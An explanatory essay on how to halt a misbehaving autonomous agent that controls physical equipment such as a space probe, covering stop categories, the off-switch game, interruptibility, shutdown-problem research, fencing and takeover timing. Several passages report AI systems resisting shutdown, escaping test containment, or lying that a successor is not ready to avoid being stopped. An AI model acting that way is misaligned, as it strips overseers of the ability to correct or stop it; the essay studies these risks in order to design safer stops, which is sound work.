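# Shutting Down a Misbehaving Autonomous Agent, and Why It Is Hard in Complex Physical Systems

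## What it means to halt an agent that is running something

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on its own over time. Some agents only handle files and messages, while others control physical equipment such as spacecraft, vehicles or chemical plants. Halting an agent, or killing it, means ending its operation entirely, so that it issues no further commands. People may need to do this because the software has a defect, an attacker has taken control of it, or the agent has chosen a course of action that its operators never wanted. Ending the program takes only a moment, but the equipment and the work the program was doing remain.

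An uncrewed probe far from Earth might have an onboard agent that does most of a flight controller's job. The agent schedules power for the heaters and instruments, turns the craft to keep sunlight on the solar panels, and points the antenna at Earth when a radio contact is due. If it starts issuing wrong commands, such as firing the thrusters for a manoeuvre nobody planned, halting it stops the firings but also stops the power scheduling, pointing and radio contacts, because the same program controls them all. The panels then drift away from the Sun, the battery runs down, and the antenna no longer points at Earth, which makes it harder for engineers to repair the fault.

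An agent's *duties* are the tasks that must still be done after it is halted. The *successor* is the person, mechanism or other program that takes on these duties. The *takeover* transfers control to the successor, along with the knowledge it needs. The *time to harm* is how long the craft can go without adequate control before serious damage occurs. If the battery lasts two hours without sunlight and the next contact with Earth is six hours away, controllers on the ground cannot be the successor. This is one reason spacecraft have a safe mode, a reduced state in which simple onboard software keeps the craft powered, warm and in radio contact while it awaits commands.

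The same concern arises with spacecraft computers. A design rule reproduced by the NASA Office of Logic Design calls, where necessary, for a computer that can restart or recover after a failure with "a minimum specified effect on the tasks being performed". For spacecraft with people on board, NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2023) also requires designers to show that the crew can recover the system as far as possible after a failure, and can get to safety if full recovery is impossible.

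### From one rejected command to a kill

An operator can do several things before killing the agent. The mildest is to reject a single command. A checking program between the agent and the thrusters blocks any firing command that breaks a rule, while the agent and everything else keep running. But the checker has to detect that the command is wrong, and the agent may try again a second later or achieve the same result with a command that no rule covers.

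If more bad firings seem likely, the operator can take away the agent's control of the thrusters. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions interrupt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) uses the term "soft stop" for measures that reduce an agent's permissions or its access to tools. The agent keeps scheduling power and radio contacts, but the disabled function may also have had legitimate uses. If the thrusters helped keep the antenna pointed at Earth, nothing is now assigned to that task.

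Suspension goes further and stops the agent from choosing actions. Its memory survives, including its plan and its record of the craft's condition, so the agent can resume later or a successor can read that memory. Meanwhile, nobody performs the agent's duties, and the time to harm begins to count down. The record also becomes outdated, since an hour later the battery charge and the direction of the Sun will have changed.

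Replacing an agent gives its equipment to another controller, which continues the agent's duties as well as it can. The agent may keep running while disconnected from the equipment, which lets engineers watch what it would have done. Killing the agent ends this observation and loses what the agent knew, unless someone has saved its memory. It also doesn't cancel commands the agent has already sent. A firing queued in the thruster electronics will still happen unless someone clears the queue. Perez makes the same point about software agents spread over many services, where a stop in one place may leave the activity running in another.

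This order ranks the interventions by how much the agent loses, and ranking them by harm to the craft gives a different order. Replacement takes more from the agent than suspension does but is much safer for the craft, because a suspended agent with no successor leaves every duty undone. Killing the agent may do the craft almost no harm if a successor is ready, but may lead to the loss of the craft if there is none. Restarting the same agent is also a good option when the fault was a temporary memory error, but it helps little if the agent will reason its way to the same wrong manoeuvre again.

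### How machinery stops: the three categories

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" partly because it presents stopping as a single act after which the machine no longer runs. Machine builders abandoned that view some time ago. IEC 60204-1, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them for a robot arm.

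A category 0 stop removes power immediately. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes this as an uncontrolled stop in which each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, carrying the casting with it. If the gripper needs power to grip, the casting falls. Once the arm has stopped, only the brakes hold it up. Omron's *Techman Robot Safety Manual* warns that the arm may sag under gravity if someone releases the brakes without motor power, and instructs the operator to be ready to support it.

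In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to rest under control and then lose power. The arm stays on its path, so the casting comes to rest without a jolt. On one industrial controller, according to ABB's *Product manual*, the power goes off after about one second. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards, so the motors can keep holding the load but could also move it. Although this would seem the gentlest option for the casting, wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, rules out category 2 for shutdown in the event of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

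According to Schneider Electric's summary of the related emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine is for. Universal Robots, according to its glossary, uses a category 0 stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the fault is in the safety-related parts of the control system. An orderly stop needs a working controller, so it may not be available if the controller has failed. The probe's operators face the same problem when they cannot trust the agent to put the craft in order before it shuts down.

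The categories also cover only how a machine comes to rest. A robot cell on a factory floor can stand idle until Monday without anyone taking over the arm's work. Other equipment cannot be left idle, and some cannot safely be stopped suddenly. In a process plant, as Perez notes, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in sequence.

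### What "safe" means, and for how long

Engineers use three terms, inconsistently, for the condition they want after a fault. The first is the *safe state*. The IEC's draft general standard for control electronics, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), defines it as the state of the equipment "when safety is achieved", where safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. The draft counts only harm to people, so permanently losing contact with an uncrewed probe would not count. For spacecraft, harm must therefore include the loss of the craft. A usable definition of a safe state is then a condition in which the system can remain for a stated time without serious harm.

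The stated time matters because, according to a note to the IEC draft's definition, some safe states exist only while something continuously controls the equipment. That control may have to last for a short or an indefinite period. Unlike a parked car, an aircraft in level flight is safe only while someone or something flies it.

*Fail-safe* describes a system designed to go to a safe state when a fault occurs. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *fail safe* as a way of terminating functions that prevents damage to specified resources. NASA's 2018 handbook of safety definitions is broader: a fail-safe system can sustain a failure and still "safely terminate or control the operation". The difference matters in practice because a probe that shuts everything off meets NIST's definition only if the shutdown itself does no damage. *Fail-operational* describes a system designed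 to keep performing its essential function after a fault, because stopping would itself cause harm. The NASA handbook classes electronic equipment as essential if it performs an operation that "must be continued to completion without termination". The engine burn that puts a probe into orbit around a planet is a plausible example.

In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that publications on cars used these words in overlapping and sometimes contradictory senses, and proposed a stricter scheme. For a combination of faults *f*, they assign the system a value *o(f)*: 1 if it stays in a safe state and keeps its function, 0 if it stays in a safe state but gives up its function, and −1 otherwise. When the system keeps its function, they compare its remaining performance with that expected of a fault-free system.

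| Behaviour under fault combination *f* | *o(f)* | Function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | continues | at least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | continues | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | 0 | ceases | none |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | no safe state | not considered |

Under this scheme, a probe that stops its science work and keeps only power, heat and radio running is not fail-operational with respect to its whole mission. Stolte and colleagues also cite an older, looser usage from Kopetz's work on real-time systems, which requires only a minimal level of service after a failure. The looser sense is better suited to halting an agent, because the first concern is whether essential duties continue.

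The label always applies to a particular *f*. A system may be fail-safe for one broken sensor and fail-unsafe for two, and a single combination the designers missed is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system. Twenty distinct faults can occur in more than a million combinations. The label also depends on what surrounds the failed part. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system with two motors, in which motor A applies no torque when it fails. The steering is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if B can supply less but still enough to drive safely. Motor A can stop safely because motor B is there, and in much the same way, whether an agent can be halted safely depends on its successor.

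A stopping procedure may not make a system safe, even if its name suggests that it does. Vehicle standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for outcomes such as a stop at the roadside when an automated car cannot finish its trip. Stolte and colleagues point out that, under one standard's wording, the risk in this condition may still exceed the acceptable level. Legislators have adopted similar vocabulary. According to Perez, the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to come to a halt "in a safe state" but does not specify what counts as one.

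### When the faulty part is the reasoning

The steering example works because a motor is a distinct part with known ways of failing. Stolte and colleagues assume throughout that faults are discrete and distinguishable, and that the designers have specified the system sufficiently. IEC (1998) did not use the concept of fail-safe in the first edition of its standard. The committee accepted that the concept may have value where failure modes are well defined and complexity is fairly low, but judged it inappropriate for the full range of systems that the standard covered. That edition is long out of date, and IEC (2025) has circulated a draft third edition with definitions that extend to artificial intelligence. But the doubt about complexity applies more strongly to an agent than to anything the committee probably had in mind in 1998.

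An autonomous agent decides what to do next by searching among possible actions. A complete search would take far more time and memory than any machine has, so the agent picks an action that looks good enough. In *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, David Atkinson (2015) conjectured that deciding with limited time and information is a principal source of faults that ordinary automation does not have. These faults lead to wrong decisions even though the hardware works and the program runs as written.

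Atkinson's clearest example is conflict between goals. No planning program can guarantee finding every conflict among its goals in reasonable time, so some appear only after the plan has started. He illustrates this with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has a secret mission of the highest priority and a standing policy of protecting the crew. When the two conflict, it relaxes the policy and kills the crew. Atkinson argues that an ordinary mechanism, relaxing a constraint in favour of a higher-priority goal, would be enough to produce this behaviour.

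He left open what "fail safe" and "fail operational" mean once an autonomous system is faulty or an attacker has subverted it, listing the question among topics for future research. The question is hard because an identical backup, the usual remedy for a failed computer, will probably reach the same conclusion if it has the same software and data. Operators also cannot rely on the agent to report whether the craft is in a safe state, because they now doubt its judgement.

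Atkinson also considered whether an agent would obey an order to stop. Many robots already generate their own maintenance goals. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, interrupts its work to recharge. He expected designers to give robots for urban rescue or the battlefield a default goal of self-preservation. If such a robot misbehaved and received a shutdown command, the command would conflict with that goal, and in some situations the robot could ignore it. A rule for settling priorities would be enough to cause this, even in a robot without self-awareness. Atkinson also listed a milder fault, which he called indifference, in which the machine drops a goal that a human has given it because other goals rank higher. This could also lead it to ignore a shutdown command.

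This was a conjecture, and Atkinson ran no experiment. Eleven years later, Perez cited controlled tests in which language models resisted shutdown. He also argues that the behaviour now occurs outside the laboratory, pointing to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. But in his account those agents escaped containment, which is different from disobeying an order to stop. None of this evidence comes from an agent running a spacecraft or a plant, but it is reason enough to design a stop that does not depend on the agent's consent.

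A stop that doesn't depend on the agent's consent has to come from outside, by cutting the agent's power or its access to the equipment. Like a category 0 stop, this is abrupt and leaves the agent no time to hand over its duties. Perez quotes a condition for one formal proposal that ranks the stop command above every other goal. The proposal works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". For the probe, that infrastructure is whatever will keep the panels pointed at the Sun and the antenna at Earth once the agent has stopped. Anyone considering halting such an agent therefore has to establish when no milder intervention would work, and who or what can take over its duties in time.

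## When halting is the best or only choice: the decision argument

Halting is the only remedy for a misbehaving agent when nobody can correct its goals or its model of the equipment before serious damage occurs, no trusted check can tell its good commands from its bad ones, and its operators cannot confine it to functions in which it is harmless. If any of these conditions does not hold, a milder intervention exists.

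Suppose the probe's agent orders unplanned thruster firings because its model of the craft contains the wrong mass. Engineers who find the error can send the correct mass and leave the agent running, so all its duties continue. But if the correction takes six hours to prepare and send, and the next bad firing is an hour away, it will arrive too late to prevent that firing. The fault may also lie in the agent's goals, or in a trained neural network whose faults nobody can locate, in which case there is no single figure to correct.

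A check on thruster firings can work even when nobody understands the fault. If ground controllers have approved a schedule of every legitimate firing, a simple program can block all others. This fails when some legitimate firings can't be scheduled, such as one to stop an unexpected spin. To judge such a firing, the checker would need roughly the same information as the agent and about the same ability to reason. If it instead blocked every doubtful firing, it would also block the one that stops the spin.

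Confinement works when operators can remove the function that the agent is using to do harm, such as control of the thrusters. It fails when every remaining function is dangerous. For example, an agent that controls only the heaters can still freeze the fuel lines. Disconnecting the agent from all the equipment while leaving it running is no less disruptive to the craft than halting it, and both have the drawbacks discussed below.

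*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) describes a household robot that wrecks the living-room furniture in between mopping the kitchen and cleaning the toilet. Its owner can install a fix that aborts the sequence of movements whenever the wrecking starts, and the robot can continue mopping. Hooker would let the owner lock the robot in a closet if it did nothing except destroy furniture. He holds that people owe some respect to a machine that acts on reasons, so interference should do no more than prevent the wrongdoing. An owner who rejects that ethical view still has a practical reason to try the fix first, because it preserves the robot's useful work.

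### The off-switch game

Even when halting is the only remedy, the operators can leave the agent running, so they have to compare the two options. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known formal treatment of an off switch, analyses a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. The robot moves first, and it can carry out a planned action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

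Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, with switching off worth 0. A rational human who knows *U* allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. The robot doesn't know *U*, but suppose it assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth 10 and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action in the bad case. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving the switch working.

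Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. A robot that is certain of *U* learns nothing from the human's decision, so any chance of a human mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch. Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them. In the paper's simulations, this loss of value was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, later extended the analysis to arbitrary robot beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

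The assumption of a rational human is a strong one. Perez describes the death of a man who became caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the opposite case, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They attribute this to the toddler's limited reasoning and add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. But a car that halts in moving traffic may also need someone to steer it. A passenger who cannot drive may judge correctly that the car is misbehaving and still be unable to take over.

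### What a halt costs

The game sets the value of being switched off at zero "without loss of generality". Mathematically this is fair, since only differences between outcomes matter, and *U* can be read as the value of the action compared with switching off. But it is easy to take zero to mean that a halt does no harm. A single fixed value also hides the way the outcome depends on the successor. So let a halt have its own expected cost:

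cost of halting = *k* + (1 − *s*)*L*

Halting causes a loss *k*, such as lost observations and staff time, even if all goes well. The takeover succeeds with probability *s*, and if it fails there is a further loss *L*, which for the probe could be the whole craft. If continued misbehaviour would cause a loss *M*, halting is the better choice when *k* + (1 − *s*)*L* < *M*, or equivalently when *s* > 1 − (*M* − *k*)/*L*.

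The following figures are illustrative. Continued misbehaviour costs 30, *k* is 5 and *L* is 1,000.

| Chance that takeover succeeds (*s*) | Expected cost of halting | Cost of continued misbehaviour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30 | halt |
| 0.99 | 15 | 30 | halt |
| 0.975 | 30 | 30 | equal |
| 0.95 | 55 | 30 | leave running |

A successor that works 95 times in 100 is not good enough here. Suppose the misbehaviour has an expected loss of 30 because it carries a 3% chance of losing the craft. Halting with *s* at 0.95 replaces this with a 5% chance of losing the craft, and adds *k*.

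The agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. A principal without a good successor does best to tolerate some misbehaviour, up to a cost of 55 when *s* is 0.95. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, warns that people may be tempted to keep benefiting from an agent when they ought to shut it down. In this example, the principal would leave the agent running even without that temptation, because doing so costs less. An agent that keeps no record a successor could use also lowers *s*, so the principal will tolerate more misbehaviour from it, whether or not the agent intends this.

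But if the craft were drifting towards a crewed station, *M* could easily exceed 1,005, and halting would be right even with no successor.

Operators can also revisit the choice later. Suppose the misbehaviour causes a loss of 3 an hour for ten hours, and a radio contact in three hours will let engineers on the ground help with the takeover, raising *s* from 0.95 to 0.99. The loss is 55 if they halt the agent now and 30 if they never halt it. If they wait for the contact and then halt it, the loss is 9 + 15 = 24, so waiting is the best of the three plans. This assumes that the misbehaviour does not get worse in the meantime, which may be hard to know if nobody understands its cause.

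It is also hard to estimate *s* precisely enough. To be 95% confident that *s* is above 0.975, an operator would need 119 consecutive successful takeovers, assuming that the trials are independent and resemble the real event. Rehearsals with a healthy agent may not resemble the real event. The fault that made the agent misbehave may also have corrupted the records that the successor needs, in which case rehearsals would overestimate *s*.

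Putting the loss from a halt back into the off-switch game changes the incentives for both the human and the robot. With a perfect successor, a halt loses 5, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. The robot's gain from a working switch falls from 4 to 2. With *s* at 0.99, a halt loses 15, so the human will not press the switch even in the bad case, where letting the robot act loses only 10. Waiting is then worth 2, the same as acting at once, so a robot that cares about the human's interests has no reason to protect the switch.

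*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) allows for these costs by defining an agent as solving the shutdown problem only if the expected utility to the human is not negative. An agent that loses the craft by obeying the command could therefore fail. The paper also distinguishes the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which also covers any subagents.

### An interruption that needs a substitute

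Orseau and Armstrong (2016) address a different problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*: how to interrupt a learning agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a bigger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing then, so it has more reason to stay indoors and sort boxes, although its owners would rather it brought boxes in.

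Their solution is to make the interruption part of the robot's own behaviour. The robot normally follows a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it has learned. When interrupted, it follows an *interruption policy* that its designers have supplied, which might make it step away from a cliff or stop all motion. At each step, the robot follows the interruption policy with probability θ × *I*, where *I* depends on what has happened so far, such as an operator's signal, and θ is an upper limit on the probability.

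In this sense, an interruption is a takeover by a second policy, which exists before anyone presses the button and takes control immediately. In a warehouse, that policy may only need to stop all motion, since the boxes can be left outside. On the probe, it would have to perform the agent's duties, so somebody must have built a successor first. The definition of safe interruptibility concerns only what the agent learns, so it covers any interruption policy, however well or badly that policy performs the duties.

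Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards, can be made safely interruptible without changing how it learns. A related algorithm, Sarsa, needs a small modification because it learns from the actions the agent takes, including those an interruption forces on it. The guarantee has two drawbacks for spacecraft operators. An agent that is always interrupted in certain situations may never learn what to do there, so θ, the probability that pressing the button interrupts the agent, may have to start below 1 and approach it over time, and some early presses would then have no effect. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time, which a probe with a dead battery cannot do.

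### Useful agents and the command to stop

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) examines whether an agent that plans ahead would accept a shutdown. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the resulting theorem and criticises how others use it. The agent can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, it will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and it will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

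*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports that Thornley also showed that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about being shut down. Usefulness therefore trades off against willingness to be shut down. An agent's duties make this trade-off worse. The more necessary work the agent does well, the more it can expect to achieve by staying on, and the more a successor has to take over if it stops.

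Thorstad's main objection to the claim that useful agents must resist shutdown is that a shutdown request gives the agent new information. The agent should then think it more likely that carrying on will end badly. If it cares about people's preferences, it will also regard defying a request as worse than carrying on when nobody has objected. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it but drops it when told to. The objection is fair, but it depends on the agent believing the warning or caring about the person giving it, and a malfunctioning agent may do neither.

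Thorstad also changes Thornley's first requirement so that the agent must shut down on request only in specified circumstances. One of these could be that a successor is ready, so that the agent's duties would still be carried out. But a misbehaving agent could then refuse to stop by claiming that the successor was not ready. Its operators would have no reason to trust that claim, so something other than the agent has to judge whether the successor is ready.

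Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, including those by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad describes, but resistance doesn't necessarily change whether operators should try to halt an agent or tolerate its misbehaviour. If the attempt fails and changes nothing, they face the same misbehaviour they would have faced without trying. The attempt is therefore worth making whenever a successful halt would be worthwhile, unless a failed attempt has drawbacks of its own or provokes the agent into doing something worse.

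One response to Thornley's theorem is to train agents not to care how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026) in which agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the game longer. The training encouraged them to choose at random between shorter and longer games, and to collect as many coins as the chosen length allowed. They learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button, and the trained agent is no more likely to choose the longer game however many extra coins it offers. An agent with duties that doesn't care how long it runs may also not care whether its work continues. The coin count also gives it no reason to leave things in good order for a successor.

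Benavoli and colleagues instead make obedience to the stop command more important than any task. Any finite bonus for obeying fails if there are enough unfinished tasks. For example, if the bonus is 100 and each unfinished task is worth 40, the agent obeys when two tasks remain, worth 80, but evades the command when three remain, worth 120. An infinite bonus makes the differences between tasks negligible, so the agent can no longer choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the agent compare options first by whether they comply with the instruction about shutdown, and consider their value for the task only to break a tie.

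Such an agent never weighs its duties against the command, however much is at stake, so the person giving the command has to do all of that weighing. This is why Benavoli and colleagues require surrounding infrastructure that can manage the transition to a safe state. In their example, a qualified pilot takes over when an aircraft's autopilot shuts down. Where no human operator is available, they expect the system to enter a fail-safe state.

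They also argue that shutdown is easier to make the top priority than a rule such as "do not kill". Read strictly, that rule could forbid a robot to drive, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think the consequences of a shutdown, by contrast, can be modelled explicitly. This is convincing for an autopilot, whose duties pilots already know how to perform, but less so for the probe, because the stop command itself could lose the craft, and the size of that risk depends on a successor that may never have taken over before.

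### An agent whose main goal is to be switched off

Conitzer proposes giving an agent the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its secondary goal. The agent runs inside two barriers, and the button that shuts it down lies between them. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, but an agent of ordinary ability can't get through it and does the useful work instead. An agent that becomes dangerously capable breaks through the inner barrier, presses the button and stops. For example, designers worried about an agent gaining unrestricted web access could set up a website that shuts the agent down when it visits.

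Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, had discussed a similar agent and warned that it would itself be a safety risk, because giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. Conitzer recognizes this risk and asks for a shutdown that is quick and graceful, with little effect on anything else, so that the agent does not end its own operation by blowing up the world. For an agent with duties, speed and little effect can conflict, because a quick shutdown leaves no time to hand over its work, and stopping that work may itself have a large effect.

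The greater difficulty is timing. In the off-switch game, a human can consider the successor when deciding whether to press the switch, but in Conitzer's design the agent halts when it reaches the button, whether or not anyone is ready. He considers a case in which the inner barrier holds for so long that people come to depend on the agent, perhaps for their survival, before it works out how to shut itself down. To make a late shutdown less likely, he suggests building the barrier from puzzles that an agent solves either immediately or never.

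If the agent shut itself down anyway, people might go back to an earlier, less capable one. Conitzer points out that this could fail too. If the agent escaped because the world had changed, for example through a widely publicised discovery, earlier agents might now be able to shut themselves down as well. People who still needed the work done would have a strong reason to restart the agent behind a stronger inner barrier, but Conitzer warns that doing this straight away would make the original safeguard pointless.

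## How a successor takes over: designs and their time limits

A computer that stops as soon as something inside it breaks is much easier to replace than one that keeps running and produces wrong results. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed building reliable systems from fail-stop processors, which halt automatically after an internal failure, before its effects are visible outside the processor.

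A halted processor's tasks still need doing, so a year later Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* added two requirements. To take over the tasks, other processors must be able to detect the halt and read how far the tasks had got. Each processor records its progress in *stable storage*, a part of its memory that survives any failure and that every other processor can read. Designers install *N* + *f* processors for an application that needs *N* and has to survive *f* failures, and the survivors divide a halted processor's work among themselves.

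Real processors don't behave this way, but Schneider shows how to approximate this behavior with ordinary hardware. To survive a single failure, two processors run the same program and three more each hold a copy of the stored data. Whenever the program writes to stable storage, the three storage processors compare the requests from its two copies. If the requests match, they make the change. If the requests differ, or one is missing, they record a failure and order both copies of the program to halt. Surviving *k* failures takes *k* + 1 processors for the program and 2*k* + 1 for storage. No finite number of processors gives complete protection.

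A misbehaving agent lacks the first of Schneider's properties by definition, since it keeps issuing commands after its reasoning has failed. Other programs can detect that the agent is running, but they cannot easily detect that its reasoning has failed. The agent may well have stable storage, so its records would survive a halt, but some may be wrong because the agent wrote them itself. Schneider's comparison would not catch the fault, because two identical copies of the agent would probably make the same mistake and issue matching requests. His proof excludes the case in which every copy fails together, because that would take more failures than the design allows for.

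### Cutting off the old controller first

Since the agent will not stop itself, something else has to stop it and make sure that it has stopped. Operators of computer clusters have dealt with this problem for decades. A cluster is a group of computers that share services such as a database, so that one can take over when another fails. When a computer stops answering, the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or the network between them has failed. Sabel and Marzullo (1994) state in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* that crashes cannot be detected reliably in a system without guarantees about timing. Kleppmann (2016), in an essay on how programs share resources, calls a timeout only a guess that something is wrong. He mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. During that delay, a healthy computer would have appeared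 to have crashed.

Clusters therefore *fence* a suspect computer, cutting it off from the shared resources before its replacement starts. Red Hat's *Fencing* calls the usual method STONITH, for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head". The cluster forces the suspect offline even if it already looks dead, because an unresponsive machine may still be changing data. SUSE's *Fencing and STONITH* also describes a narrower method, which locks the machine out of one resource, such as its disks, without resetting it or switching off its power.

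The device that cuts off a suspect machine must not depend on that machine. Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* rules out any device that relies on the machine being active, such as one that logs in to it over the network. Clusters also use fencing when a service does not stop on command. According to ClusterLabs' *Why Is Fencing Necessary?*, the service cannot safely start anywhere else until the cluster has fenced the machine it was running on. Likewise, if an agent ignores a shutdown command, its operators must cut it off before a successor can safely take over.

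If the cluster skips this step, two computers may run the same service at once, which engineers call split brain. ClusterLabs explains that when two machines use the same network address, messages go to one or the other at random, making the address useless. Two machines writing to the same database can corrupt it.

Two controllers may give the same physical equipment conflicting orders. *Formal Verification of Consistency for Systems with Redundant Controllers* (Johansson, Pourvatan and colleagues, 2024) studies the paired controllers that run refineries and hydropower plants. The primary controller operates the plant. At regular intervals, it sends the backup a copy of its state and a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is working. If the connection between them breaks, the heartbeats stop arriving and the backup takes over, even though the primary is still in charge. Without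 the connection, their records begin to differ, and one may open a valve while the other is trying to close it.

Johansson and colleagues examined one remedy that uses a network switch as a tiebreaker. A backup that stops receiving heartbeats takes over only if it can reach the switch, and a primary that can reach neither this switch nor an agreed alternative gives up its role. This prevents most conflicts, but it sometimes leaves the plant with no controller. When the team tested the method with software that explores possible sequences of events, they still found a case with two primaries. It arose because the backup took over without testing the switch if heartbeats stopped on both of the plant's networks simultaneously. The designers had allowed this because they thought it unlikely that both networks would fail together.

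To fix this, Johansson and colleagues used a lease, a right to control the equipment that expires unless the holder renews it. But a lease works only if its holder stops when it expires. Kleppmann describes a program that obtains a lease and then freezes while the computer frees unused memory, which occasionally takes minutes. The lease expires, a second program takes over, and the first resumes and writes its data as if it still held the lease. Kleppmann solves this by numbering the leases. If the first program's lease is number 33 and the second's is 34, the storage system rejects any write numbered 33 once it has accepted one numbered 34.

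The probe's thrusters could work the same way. Once the successor had sent a command numbered 34, the thruster electronics would refuse everything numbered 33. That would include firings the agent had queued earlier, provided the electronics checked the number at the moment of firing. However, Kleppmann had slow programs in mind, and a misbehaving agent might label its next command 35, so the numbers would have to come from a source the agent cannot imitate.

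This matters most when nobody can confirm that the agent is off. If the successor starts anyway, the two controllers may turn the craft in opposite directions and waste fuel, but waiting for confirmation drains the battery. If the thrusters reject the agent's commands, the successor can start before anyone knows whether the agent is still running.

### The time condition

A takeover has four steps, and all of them must fit within the time to harm:

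detection + decision + transfer of control + recovery < time to harm

Detection ends when someone or something registers the fault. The decision is the choice to halt the agent. Transfer includes fencing the agent and starting the successor, and recovery lasts until the successor has the equipment under adequate control again. The time limit runs from the moment adequate control ends, which may be long before the halt. If the agent turned the panels away from the Sun an hour before anyone noticed, that hour counts toward the limit.

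Suppose the probe's battery holds 600 watt-hours of usable energy and the craft draws 200 watts when its panels receive no sunlight. The battery then lasts 600 / 200 = 3 hours. Engineers on the ground contact the craft once a day. The following times are illustrative.

| Step | Successor on the ground | Successor on board |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | up to 24 hours | 10 minutes |
| Decision | 1 hour | 1 minute |
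| Transfer of control | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Recovery (turning the panels to the Sun) | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total | up to 25 hours 40 minutes | 45 minutes |

The ground team could save the craft only if the next contact began within 1 hour 20 minutes of the fault, since their remaining steps take 1 hour 40 minutes. For a fault at a random time of day, the chance of this is about 1 in 18. Switching off enough equipment to halve the load extends the battery's life to 6 hours, but lasting until the ground team had finished could mean running the whole craft on about 23 watts, which would probably leave too little power for the heaters.

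An onboard successor therefore has to point the panels at the Sun. In this example, doing so uses 150 watt-hours, a quarter of the battery's capacity. If the agent had already drained the battery to a quarter, the successor would have no margin. Detection takes up most of the time before the turn, and there is a limit to how much designers can shorten it. A monitor that reacts to a loss of sunlight after ten seconds, rather than ten minutes, would sometimes halt a healthy agent because of a brief shadow.

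Once the panels face the Sun, the craft can wait for the ground team to take over its remaining duties, but the successor has to keep working for up to a day until then. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, gives the usual formula, e^(−λ*t*), for the probability that a system with failure rate λ runs for a time *t* without failing. At an average of one failure per 1,000 hours, the successor has a 97.6% chance of lasting 24 hours and a 95.3% chance of lasting 48. In the earlier cost example, halting was worthwhile only if the takeover had more than a 97.5% chance of success, so a single missed radio contact would make halting the wrong choice.

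Some equipment fails too quickly for a person to take over. In studies, drivers have taken seconds to take control, while a balancing machine can fall over in much less time. In such cases, both the successor and the decision to use it have to be automatic.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

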